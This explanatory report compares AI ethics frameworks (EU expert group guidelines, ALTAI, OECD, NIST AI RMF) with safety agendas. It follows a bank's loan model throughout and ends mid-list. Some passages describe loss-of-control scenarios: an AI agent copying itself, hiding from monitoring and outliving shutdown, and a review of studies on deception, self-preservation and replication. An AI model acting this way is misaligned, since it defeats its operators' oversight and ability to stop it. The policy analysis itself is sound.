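# Trustworthy AI frameworks: fairness, robustness, privacy and explainability under one heading

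## What trustworthy-AI frameworks are and what they are compared with

Trustworthy-AI frameworks are documents that list the properties an AI system should have before people rely on it and set out a process for checking them. The usual properties are fairness, robustness, privacy, explainability, human oversight and accountability. Governments, standards bodies and companies have written such frameworks since the late 2010s. The best known are the 2019 ethics guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), a 52-member panel appointed by the European Commission, and the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Safety agendas are another approach to AI risk that developed alongside these frameworks. They are research and policy programmes that centre on severe harm from highly capable AI, including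 the possibility that people lose control of it.

### A bank and its loan model

Suppose a bank wants a model to score loan applications. Its data team trains one to predict who will repay, using ten years of past loans with each borrower's income, debts, job and payment history. On old loans that the team held back for testing, the model picks out defaulters better than the bank's loan officers did. Under a trustworthy-AI framework, the bank would also need to check the model's fairness, robustness, privacy and explainability before using it.

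Fairness means that a model does not treat people worse because of their group, whether or not anyone intended it. A bank's model trained on old loans can pick up the prejudices of past loan officers along with their good sense, even if the data has no column for race or sex. The bank therefore has to compare how the model treats different groups, and even a good result may not be enough. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter of the AI RMF that defines these terms, warns that a system with balanced predictions across groups can still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

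A robust model keeps performing well when conditions change. If the ten years were good years, the bank does not know how reliable the scores will be in a recession. Robustness also covers deliberate manipulation, such as by a broker who discovers that splitting one debt into two raises a client's score.

Privacy is about control over who collects personal information, who sees it and what others can infer from it. For the bank, the questions include whether former customers agreed to let it train a model on their records and whether someone with access to the model could extract those records. NIST also counts inference as a privacy risk. Card payments, for example, can reveal an illness that the applicant never mentioned.

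Explainability means that people can get an account of how the model reached its output, in terms they can use. A loan applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, a loan officer wants to know whether to believe the score, and an engineer is looking for a bug. One explanation will rarely serve all of them, so NIST advises fitting the description to the reader's role and knowledge.

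Human oversight means that people can follow what the system does, step in, and overrule or stop it. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis on safe and fair autonomous systems, lists the three forms in the HLEG guidelines. A human in the loop takes part in each decision, a human on the loop watches the system and can intervene, and a human in command decides whether and when to use it. A person can be formally in the loop and still oversee very little, as when a loan officer has forty seconds per file and must justify every departure from the score in writing.

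Accountability means somebody answers for the outcome. The bank needs a named owner for the model and records detailed enough for an auditor to reconstruct a decision. A rejected applicant needs somewhere to take a complaint.

Earnest Operations, a student lender in Massachusetts, faced several of these questions after it had used models to decide who could borrow, on what terms and at what price, as DLA Piper explained in *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). The state's attorney general alleged that the company had not assessed its underwriting for discriminatory effects, and that both the models and the process for overriding them lacked proper oversight, the National Law Review reported. Earnest settled for $2.5 million, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's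 Office. The agreement took the place of a court order, so these remain allegations. The allegation about overrides still matters because overriding is the human step that is supposed to catch the model's mistakes.

Banks in Singapore started earlier. The country's central bank issued principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for the financial sector, then convened more than 25 banks, insurers and AI firms to make the principles usable. A core team that included the banks HSBC and UOB spent 2020 developing a method for checking fairness, with credit scoring as one of its case studies, as the Gradient Institute recounts in *Monetary Authority of Singapore*. In the method's five parts, the bank describes what the system is for, examines data and models for unintended bias, measures who is disadvantaged, justifies its use of personal attributes, and examines how it monitors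 the system afterwards. Standard Chartered and HSBC later helped develop a similar assessment for transparency and applied it to credit risk scoring, Mondo Visione reported.

### How six properties ended up on one list

Grouping these properties together is a choice. Different groups of researchers worked on them, with their own conferences and their own ideas of a good result. In 2006, cryptographers defined differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an algorithm outputs. Research on robustness grew after 2013, when a team found that changes to an image too small for people to see could make a neural network misread it. Work on fairness centred on a workshop series that began in 2014. The US military research agency DARPA announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016. Work on human oversight goes back to older studies of pilots and plant operators,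 and accountability comes from law and auditing. Cano Córdoba still describes the HLEG's seven requirements as something like seven fields of study, and sees no consensus on what makes an AI system trustworthy or on who has the authority to define it.

The demand for a single list came from outside these fields. Public worry about jobs, bias and malicious use led governments and international bodies to appoint expert committees, and companies began to publish their own principles. Jessica Fjeld, a researcher at Harvard, recalled in an interview that in early 2018 she felt she was hearing about a new set every other day (Berkman Klein Center, *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, 2020).

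Several teams then tried to count what the documents had in common. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched for guidelines until April 2019 and found 84, of which 88% had appeared after 2016. They read each one, coded its vocabulary and grouped the codes under eleven principles.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
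| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, equality, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | well-being, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
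| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appears in all 84. Two of the bank's six properties, robustness and human oversight, have no row of their own. Robustness is closest to the safety and security terms under non-maleficence, and oversight appears mainly as a means to another principle.

Fjeld and colleagues got somewhat different results in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which sorted the contents of 36 prominent documents under eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36, privacy and accountability in 97% each, transparency and explainability in 94%, safety and security in 81%, and human control of technology in 69%. Fairness probably appeared in every document partly because the sample was smaller and hand-picked and the themes were broader. When Ienca and Vayena extended their count to 116 documents for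 the Council of Europe (2020), they again found no principle common to all. By 2022, *Worldwide AI Ethics* covered 200 guidelines.

Documents that use the same words still disagree a good deal about what to do. Under transparency, Jobin and colleagues found calls to disclose source code, the use of data, a system's limitations, the laws that apply to it, and investments in AI. Few documents defined responsibility. Some placed it on developers, others on designers, institutions or a whole industry, and they disagreed about whether an AI system could be accountable in the way a person is.

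Private companies issued 19 of the 84 documents and government agencies issued 18. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country had issued one on its own. Jobin and colleagues also report the suspicion that companies use non-binding principles to put off regulation. Their counts cannot test this, because a document that mentions fairness is counted whether or not its issuer is sincere.

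### The version governments signed

The list with the widest official backing comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Forty-two countries signed up in May 2019, the 36 members of the time and six others, among them Argentina and Brazil, as AIhub reported in *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A month later the leaders of the G20 welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. Its five principles, as they now stand, are:

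1. inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
2. respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy named among them;
3. transparency and explainability;
4. robustness, security and safety;
5. accountability.

The principles include all six of the bank's properties, but don't give them equal prominence. Fairness and privacy share the second principle with labour rights and freedom of expression, and human oversight appears as one of the safeguards for those values. Robustness, which had no row in the 2019 count, is named in a heading. The first principle is harder to apply to a single loan model because it describes what AI should do for a society. Five recommendations to governments follow the principles. They cover research funding, the digital infrastructure around AI, policy, skills and jobs, and international cooperation.

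The text is not binding, but its adherents make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. There are now 47 adherents, including the European Union, according to the OECD. Some of the text's language has entered binding rules, since the EU and the Council of Europe, among others, use its definition of an AI system.

The OECD revised that definition in 2023, partly to make clear that it covers systems that generate text or images, and revised the principles in May 2024. The new principles address disinformation and misuse, intentional or not, and call for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. This provision applies as much to a loan model that has started rejecting everyone from one postcode as to a runaway AI. *Evolving with innovation*, the OECD's commentary on the update, explains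 that the principles address "tangible" risks such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations. The OECD leaves hypothetical scenarios to its work on likely future developments.

### The safety agenda

A safety agenda starts from an outcome to prevent and works back to the research or rules that might prevent it. In 2019 this approach was not yet clearly separate from trustworthy-AI frameworks. The 84 documents in Jobin and colleagues' survey include the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, and the principles of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology. The same table lists the commitments of a Finnish financial group. Across the 84 documents, though, "harm" mostly meant discrimination, violations of privacy or bodily injury.

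Two kinds of severe harm matter most for the comparison. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is very hard or impossible. For example, an AI agent that manages a company's cloud computing could copy itself to servers the company does not know about, hide the copies from the monitoring software, and keep running after the company shuts down the original.

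Researchers define loss of control differently. For Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, it occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They focus on the active kind, in which the system resists oversight, as the cloud agent does. In the passive kind, people hand over one decision after another, without any system resisting, until the whole becomes too complex to check. This could happen to a country's lenders with models no more capable than the bank's. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues found significant differences even between definitions from large international consultations. They proposed degrees of loss of control instead, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. On that scale, much of what people call loss of control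 is a mild deviation, and only severe and persistent cases count as strict loss of control.

Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence that this could happen "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence and not a probability. They reviewed 19 recent empirical studies of properties that would contribute to it, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They assessed whether each study measured what it was designed to measure, covered the whole property, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. The evidence was weakest on the last criterion because many tests used artificial settings. The grade covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

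Catastrophic misuse is people using AI to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A small group without laboratory training might use a model to plan the production of a dangerous pathogen and fix each failed step, then release the pathogen. The system does what its users ask, and the danger comes from what they ask for and how much more they can do with its help.

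Misuse of AI in a plot involving a pathogen differs in scale from everyday misuse such as fraud, and classifications vary in where they put it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) has one category for misuse and crime and another for catastrophic and existential risks. The second includes loss of control and the spread of dangerous capabilities, so such a plot could plausibly go in either.

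A document's vocabulary doesn't reliably show which approach it belongs to. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has "Trustworthy" in its subtitle but includes a section on assessing the risk of loss of control. The NIST framework lists "safe" as one of several characteristics, and the bank could satisfy that characteristic without considering pathogens or runaway agents.

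This report compares the approaches by which risks each one names and which laws each has shaped. A heading such as "safety" or "misuse" is weak evidence that a document covers a severe risk. The document has to describe the outcome, or require a test or safeguard aimed at it. Showing that an approach shaped a law requires evidence such as shared wording, a citation in the statute or a drafter's account of where a clause came from. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because frameworks and AI laws both draw on older law on discrimination, data protection and product safety.

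## The EU expert group's seven requirements and its checklist

The European Commission set up the HLEG in June 2018 and asked it for two documents: ethics guidelines for the people who build and use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for governments. The guidelines came first. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and finished the text in March 2019, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). Nathalie Smuha coordinated the group at the Commission, so she knows the process first-hand but also has some stake in how it looks.

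Many lists of principles already existed, but the group wanted questions that a development team could answer about its own system, so it wrote the guidelines in layers. It defined trustworthy AI by three components, set out four principles for the ethical component, derived seven requirements from those principles, and turned the requirements into a list of questions. Several members also worked on the OECD principles, which came out a month later and also use the phrase "trustworthy AI", but are more abstract.

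### From components to requirements

The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the European Commission's page introducing the group's guidelines, describes robustness as both technical and social. A well-meant system can still do harm if its makers build it badly or put it into a setting they don't understand.

The group gave guidance only on the ethical and robust components, not the lawful one. It assumed that anyone using the guidelines already complies with the law. The bank from the previous section could therefore follow the whole document without learning whether its loan model breaks discrimination law.

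The expert group separated law from ethics late in drafting the guidelines. The December version, AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), had two components, one of which combined fundamental rights, regulation and ethical principles under the name "ethical purpose". Commenters objected that this blurred legal duties with voluntary ones. According to Smuha, a small legal task force within the group then went through the text and separated the two.

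The guidelines place four principles below the components: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability, a coined term, covers both understanding how a system reached its output and knowing who answers for it. The group grounded all four principles in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and in international human rights law. Its draft had five, borrowed from AI4People, a project whose lead author, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, also sat in the group. AI4People had added explicability to four principles from medical ethics. The group later dropped beneficence, the duty to do good, which Smuha counts among the points the members disputed most.

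The requirements are specific enough for the bank to start acting on them. The table summarizes each requirement and paraphrases one question from the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), the group's final 2020 checklist.

| Requirement | What it demands | One of ALTAI's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and can supervise, overrule or stop the system | Is there a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely? |
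| Technical robustness and safety | The system resists attack, gives accurate and reproducible results, and has a fallback plan | Could low accuracy have critical or damaging consequences? |
| Privacy and data governance | The organisation protects personal data, checks its quality and controls access to it | Did the team use personal data to train or develop the system? |
| Transparency | People can trace decisions, get explanations suited to them, and know when they are dealing with AI | Does the team survey users on whether they understand the system's decisions? |
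| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The team avoids unfair bias, makes the system accessible and involves the people it affects | Did the team consider other definitions of fairness before choosing its own? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | The system is sustainable, and its makers consider its effects on society and democracy | Could the system de-skill the workforce? |
| Accountability | Auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress | Can outsiders report vulnerabilities, risks or biases? |

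Some of these questions have easy answers that are incomplete. The bank can certainly stop its model by switching the scores off and sending the files back to loan officers. Whether that is a real fallback depends on how many loan officers it still employs and whether they remember how to judge an application without a score. The question about de-skilling also concerns whether they keep that ability.

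ALTAI's fairness question is more awkward, because it makes the choice of fairness definition visible but leaves that choice to the organisation. A bank might aim for equal approval rates across groups, or for equal error rates among people who would have repaid, and it can truthfully answer that it considered both and picked one.

On transparency, the group went further than many earlier codes. Under its guidelines, people should be able to demand a suitable explanation of how a system makes decisions when it has a significant impact on their lives. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, an article published in English by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, praised the guidelines for being concrete on points like this. But they also noted that explaining a complex model can reduce accuracy, and that it was unclear how a company should meet the demand while researchers were still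 looking for an acceptable method. Sabine Köszegi, a professor of labour science in Vienna, told them that the work had above all shown how much research explainability still needed.

The seven requirements come mostly from merging the ten in the draft, which were listed alphabetically to stress that they were equally important. The final version joins privacy to data governance, robustness to safety, non-discrimination to "design for all", and human oversight to respect for human autonomy. Accountability and transparency remain separate requirements. Societal and environmental well-being is new, although much of its content appeared in the draft under the principles of doing good (beneficence) and avoiding harm. Dropping beneficence as a principle therefore removed less than it seems to.

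### What the pilot changed and what a completed checklist produces

The April 2019 guidelines contained a first assessment list. The group had meant to test it on a few specific uses of AI before publishing but ran out of time, so it proposed a public pilot instead. The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019.

More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). They could fill in a survey or upload comments and examples of good practice to an online forum. DataEthics.eu's *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* reports that the survey had separate questionnaires for technical and non-technical respondents, and that the group held fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies.

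The group presented the revised list, ALTAI, on 17 July 2020. It had reworked the questions and added an interactive web version with a glossary, references to the guidelines and worked examples. In the 2019 list, the check on fundamental rights was a question under human agency. The group moved it ahead of the seven requirements in ALTAI, so that a team considers discrimination, children's rights, data protection and free expression before stop buttons and accuracy.

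In its draft, the group promised assessment lists adapted to particular uses, and in 2019 Smuha still expected the pilot to lead to a more tailored list. But ALTAI, the list that followed the pilot, is a single general list for banks, hospitals and carmakers alike.

*How to complete ALTAI*, Insight Centre's instructions for the web tool, sensibly advises organisations to answer with a mixed team of designers, developers, data scientists, procurement officers, front-line staff, lawyers and managers. In the bank, for example, the data team knows what went into the model, but only counter staff know whether anyone overrides it.

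At the end, the team gets recommendations for improvement and a picture of how well it has met each requirement, based on its own answers, but no certificate. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) noted that the list was voluntary, that companies had no scheme for signalling that they had followed it, and that organisations could add or ignore elements as they saw fit. A good result is therefore the bank's opinion of its own model, which is weak evidence for a customer or a regulator. It can still be useful inside the bank, where the lawyers and the data scientists may be answering the same questions for the first time.

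In an early trial from the car industry, described in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in the Context of Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied ALTAI to a driver-assistance system that used machine learning and was still in development. Most of the list fitted, though they could disregard parts of the sections on human agency and transparency. They concluded that a supplier alone cannot deal with the larger questions about society and the environment. They asked for versions suited to different stages of a system's life, adaptations for particular industries, and fewer redundant questions. The 2018 draft had more or less promised the industry adaptations.

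A single case in which a team assesses its own project can't show whether another team would have reached the same result. It might not have, because two teams may leave out different questions, and many of those they both answer call for judgement. For example, when asked whether low accuracy would have damaging consequences, a loan officer who pictures a family wrongly refused a mortgage will probably say yes, while a risk manager who pictures the bank's total losses may say no. The instructions recommend bringing such people together, which could produce a better answer than either would give alone, but a second group might still disagree with the first. To find out, several teams would have to assess the same system independently and compare their answers.

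### Fifty-two members and the "red lines"

Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry representatives among the group's 52 experts, 23 from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM and the rest from lobbying associations. The group also included four ethics experts and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights, but no academic specialist in data protection. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, told them that the group was too dominated by industry. She considered the software company SAP to be in effect represented three times, through an employee, the trade association Digitaleurope, and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

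The best-known dispute was over which uses of AI Europe should rule out. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to define these "red lines". After several workshops, they produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring of the kind associated with China, automated facial identification, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

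According to Metzinger, industry members then pushed to have the term removed. Pachl said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, got it removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final guidelines, but the claims about who was responsible come from two members who were both unhappy with the result.

In Smuha's account, no bloc could impose its views on the rest, because the group's rules called for consensus and allowed a vote only if consensus failed. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissent, but nobody did. This doesn't quite contradict Metzinger and Pachl, who describe members keeping phrases out of the document, because a consensus rule makes it hard to force a phrase in but fairly easy to keep one out. The signatures don't prove much enthusiasm either, since according to the first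 page of the guidelines, members do not necessarily agree with every statement in them.

The public draft of December 2018 already lists the subjects from the workshops under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", above a note that members could not agree on how far the areas described were a concern. The heading had therefore been softened before the draft was published. The final version softened the text further. The draft said that citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government, whereas the final version requires scoring to have a clear justification and measures that are proportionate and fair.

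Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles, which is not literally true. Smuha quotes a passage on trade-offs, which the group added after the consultation, under which some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be balanced against other interests. Under the same passage, a team that finds no ethically acceptable trade-off should not go ahead with the system in that form. Metzinger's complaint is much stronger when applied to particular uses, because developers decide for themselves whether no trade-off is acceptable, and a company selling face recognition is unlikely to reach that conclusion. The group came closest to a red line on autonomous weapons, where it backed a European Parliament resolution calling for a binding common position.

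### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger made the quarrel public in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, published the week the guidelines appeared. There he called the story of trustworthy AI a marketing narrative invented by industry. He uses "ethics washing" to mean that companies take part in ethical debate to postpone or prevent binding law. He described the guidelines as a compromise to take no pride in, but also as the best text on the subject anywhere in the world.

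Smuha replied that critics who objected to the guidelines being voluntary were wrong to blame the expert group, because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and an expert group cannot make law. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and no one had announced a halt to new ones. Smuha's best evidence is the group's second document, the policy recommendations of June 2019. In it, the same 52 people asked the EU to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns", and to consider compulsory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

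The EU's AI Act, which refers to the guidelines, entered into force in August 2024, so if the aim was to prevent legislation, it failed. It is harder to rule out that the aim was to delay legislation. Klöver and Fanta report that the group broke off its discussion of new laws in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the guidelines on time, and that the delay suited Digitaleurope and its member companies. Their account describes who benefited from the delay but does not show that anyone planned it.

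A year later, in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (2020), Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, reviewed the Commission's white paper on AI, a policy document that prepared the way for legislation. The Commission had written it without direct input from the group, and members read about it in the press. The two concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They now blamed the Commission more than industry, and objected that ethics had disappeared from the policy.

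Metzinger continued to support the project. When the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021) asked whether insisting on ethical standards had been a mistake, Metzinger called the basic European idea exactly right, arguing that trustworthy technology could become Europe's selling point if people could not trust American and Chinese technology on ethical grounds. Metzinger's objection in 2019 was to promising trustworthiness without rules that would make companies deliver it. It can hardly have been to marketing as such, since the 2021 argument is also a marketing argument.

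### Whether a machine can be trustworthy

In his op-ed, Metzinger also objects to the phrase "trustworthy AI" itself, calling it "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. People can rely on a bridge or a calculator, but neither makes promises or can betray anyone. The objection is also practical, since a dishonest company with robust, accurate AI is more dangerous than one whose AI keeps breaking down. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh repeated the point in 2020, writing that companies and governments could easily use reliable and largely transparent systems for purposes that the Commission would reject.

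Other commenters had objected to the word during the consultation, and the group added a reply. As Smuha quotes it, trustworthy AI covers both the system and "all actors and processes that are part of the system's socio-technical context" throughout the system's life. In the bank's case, that includes the model, the managers who set the cut-off score, the officers who apply it and whoever handles complaints.

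This seems good enough as an answer about concepts, since trust still attaches to people and "trustworthy AI" is shorthand for an arrangement of people and machines. By 2020 Metzinger and Coeckelbergh still saw a conceptual problem but called the emphasis on trustworthiness ethically laudable.

In practice, the ALTAI checklist covers less than the definition of trustworthy AI. An organisation fills it in for a particular system and supplies all the answers itself. Suppose a lender makes its money from late fees and wants a model that finds people likely to pay late. It could document its data, test the model for bias, train its overseers and get a respectable result. An honest team member might question the business model under the societal well-being requirement, but nothing obliges the lender to act on the concern.

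### What happened to long-term risk

Among the draft's critical concerns was a section headed "Potential longer-term concerns". It opened with a warning that the subject had proved highly controversial among the members. The group then wrote that some developments might be very unlikely and yet very harmful, gave three examples, and recommended spending resources on reducing the uncertainty about them. Footnotes explained what was worrying about each:

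- Artificial consciousness could create large amounts of suffering in machines, or systems with a claim to rights.
- Artificial moral agents, which would form their own moral judgements and act on them, could make it hard to keep responsibility in human hands.
- A general AI that improved itself without supervision might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had built those values in carefully, because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived the process.

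The last of these is a fairly clear description of how people could lose control of an AI system.

The published guidelines kept the section's heading and a short paragraph beneath it, although Klöver and Fanta reported that the section "disappeared completely" apart from a hint in a footnote. In the paragraph, the group wrote that certain long-term concerns can be hypothesised, that people should keep them in mind because of possible "black swans" (events so rare that they may never have been observed), and that their potential impact calls for regular assessment. In the footnote, the group wrote that some people would give artificial general intelligence, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence and transformative AI as examples, but that many others believe these to be unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta word this footnote a little differently, possibly because their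 article is a translation from German.

They also report that two members, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. The article includes no comment from either. Smuha names nobody but confirms that the argument was bitter, saying that no other point caused as much discussion and that it went on until the last hour of the last meeting. Most members accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but they disagreed about whether general AI and artificial moral agents belonged among those risks. The split was not between industry and everyone else. The public comments were divided over the same question.

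The compromise kept the recommendation to watch for such risks and moved the examples into the footnote. It cut the explanations, including the one about a self-improving system losing its alignment with human values.

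## NIST's seven characteristics and how its framework is applied

The best-known American framework is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce that maintains physical standards such as the kilogram and writes widely used guidance on cybersecurity. Congress directed NIST to produce a framework for managing AI risk in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the agency gathered views through a request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. It released the AI RMF on 26 January 2023, for voluntary use by organisations of any size in any sector.

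NIST started from risk management, whereas the HLEG had started from fundamental rights. In risk management, an organisation works out what could go wrong, measures it and decides what to do about it. NIST still needed a list of properties to measure, and it chose seven.

### The seven characteristics

The table paraphrases NIST's account of each characteristic. The last column gives the matching step in Measure, the part of the framework that deals with testing.

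| Characteristic | What NIST means by it | What the organisation does under Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Objective evidence confirms that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it performs without failure for a given time under given conditions | Demonstrates this and documents how far the results generalise |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Demonstrates this and shows that the remaining risk is within its own tolerance |
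| Secure and resilient | The system keeps out unauthorised users, withstands unexpected events, and degrades gracefully when it has to | Evaluates and documents it |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, which accountability presupposes | Examines and documents the risks |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system's mechanisms work and what its output means for its purpose | Explains the model and interprets its output in context |
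| Privacy-enhanced | Values such as anonymity, confidentiality and control guide the design | Examines and documents the risk |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation addresses harmful bias and discrimination, out of concern for equality and equity | Evaluates it and documents the results |

In NIST's diagram, "valid and reliable" is the base for the other characteristics, because NIST considers it necessary for trustworthiness. If a bank's credit scores don't predict who repays, explaining them well is of little use. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box beside the rest, because it relates to all of them. A transparent system can still be inaccurate or unfair, but those problems are harder to detect in an opaque one.

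NIST also distinguishes three terms that many guidelines use interchangeably. Transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability can show how it reached a decision, and interpretability can show why it reached that decision and what the result means to the user. For the bank, transparency could mean a log entry showing that the model gave an application a score of 540. Explainability would let an engineer trace how income and debts produced that score, and interpretability would let the loan officer understand that 540 means, say, a one-in-eight chance of default.

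NIST distinguishes three sources of bias, none of which requires prejudice. Systemic bias might reach the loan model because the bank opened most of its branches in richer districts. Statistical bias might come from too few self-employed borrowers in the data. Human-cognitive bias occurs when a loan officer reads a low score as a judgement of the applicant's character.

Two of the HLEG's seven requirements have no matching NIST characteristic. NIST covers human oversight in its guidance on safety and in several procedural steps, and environmental impact in a single step under Measure.

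### What "safe" covers

NIST took its definition of "safe" from a technical specification by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The qualification "under defined conditions" is normal in engineering. A lift, for example, is safe up to the load stated on its plate. For an AI system, the developer or the organisation using it usually has to define the conditions. The bank can do this fairly well. It might define them as ordinary consumer loans, complete files, and unemployment within the range of its ten years of data.

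Safety under defined conditions is much harder to assess for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users can type whatever they like. A developer could define the conditions as lawful use and find the system safe even while someone is using it to plan an attack. NIST covers part of this gap under other characteristics. Its account of robustness includes unanticipated uses, and its account of resilience includes adversarial use, abuse and misuse, but neither describes mass harm.

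NIST's practical suggestions for safety include simulation, testing in the field of use, real-time monitoring, and the ability to shut down, modify or intervene in systems that deviate from what people intended or expected. The ability to intervene is a sensible precaution, but it depends on the operator noticing the deviation and on the controls working. NIST does not discuss systems that hide their deviation or work around the controls, as the cloud agent in the first section did.

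NIST also advises organisations to document risks using evidence from incidents and to learn from safety work in transport and healthcare. Those fields have improved largely by studying crashes and deaths. Studying past incidents is less useful for harms that have never happened, especially those so severe that even one occurrence would be unacceptable.

### A loan model in the four functions

Organisations apply the framework through four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, worded as outcomes to reach. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) stresses that these are not a checklist and that an organisation may select only some of them. A bank might decide to use all four functions for its loan model.

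The bank begins with Govern, before anyone looks at this particular model. It uses the applicable law, the amount of risk it is willing to take and its organisation chart to produce policies, a list of named people with defined duties, training for them, and a plan for retiring systems safely. Senior executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. The bank also compiles an inventory of its AI systems, which may reveal, for example, that the collections department has been ranking customers for two years with a tool nobody approved.

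In Map, the team documents the model's setting, intended purpose, users, expected benefits and costs, and any outside components, such as purchased credit data. It also records the limits of the model's knowledge, how people will oversee the model, and the likelihood and size of each impact. The bank's team should note that the data covers no recession. The team can draw on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. The bank then uses the record to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

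In Measure, the bank tests the model for the risks identified in Map and documents the results, along with the test sets, metrics and tools it used. It brings in internal experts who did not build the model, independent assessors, or both. It also records which risks it will not or cannot measure, which helps an auditor distinguish untested risks from absent ones.

Measure 2 covers the seven characteristics, but its requirements differ between them. An organisation has to demonstrate that its system is valid, reliable and safe, whereas for fairness it has to evaluate the system and document the results. If the loan model approves 65% of men and 58% of women with similar finances, the bank achieves the fairness outcome by documenting this gap, whether or not it considers the gap acceptable.

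NIST leaves the choice of metrics and exact thresholds, including how large a gap is too large, to human judgement. The safety step requires that the remaining risk not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, but the organisation sets that tolerance itself in Map. Two banks could therefore get identical results, reach opposite decisions and both follow the framework. This is defensible for a document meant to serve hospitals and carmakers as well as banks. But a customer learns little about how good a system is from hearing that a company uses the AI RMF, which matters more where a law refers to the framework, as some US state laws do.

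NIST's more recent work on testing keeps this flexibility. In August 2026 it published a draft method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, to help organisations build tests for their own applications. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

In Manage, the bank acts on the results. It ranks the risks and decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It might recalibrate the model, send borderline cases to a second loan officer, or withdraw the system. The bank records its choice, the remaining risk, and its plans for monitoring, appeals, incidents and switching the model off. If complaints later reveal something the team missed, the bank returns to Map. When two characteristics conflict, the measurements can show by how much, but the bank still has to choose between them.

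### The Generative AI Profile

A profile is a document that adapts the AI RMF to one technology or sector. NIST released its profile for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024, as NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page records. It covers systems that produce text, images, code and other content, and it sets out twelve risks:

- information or capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
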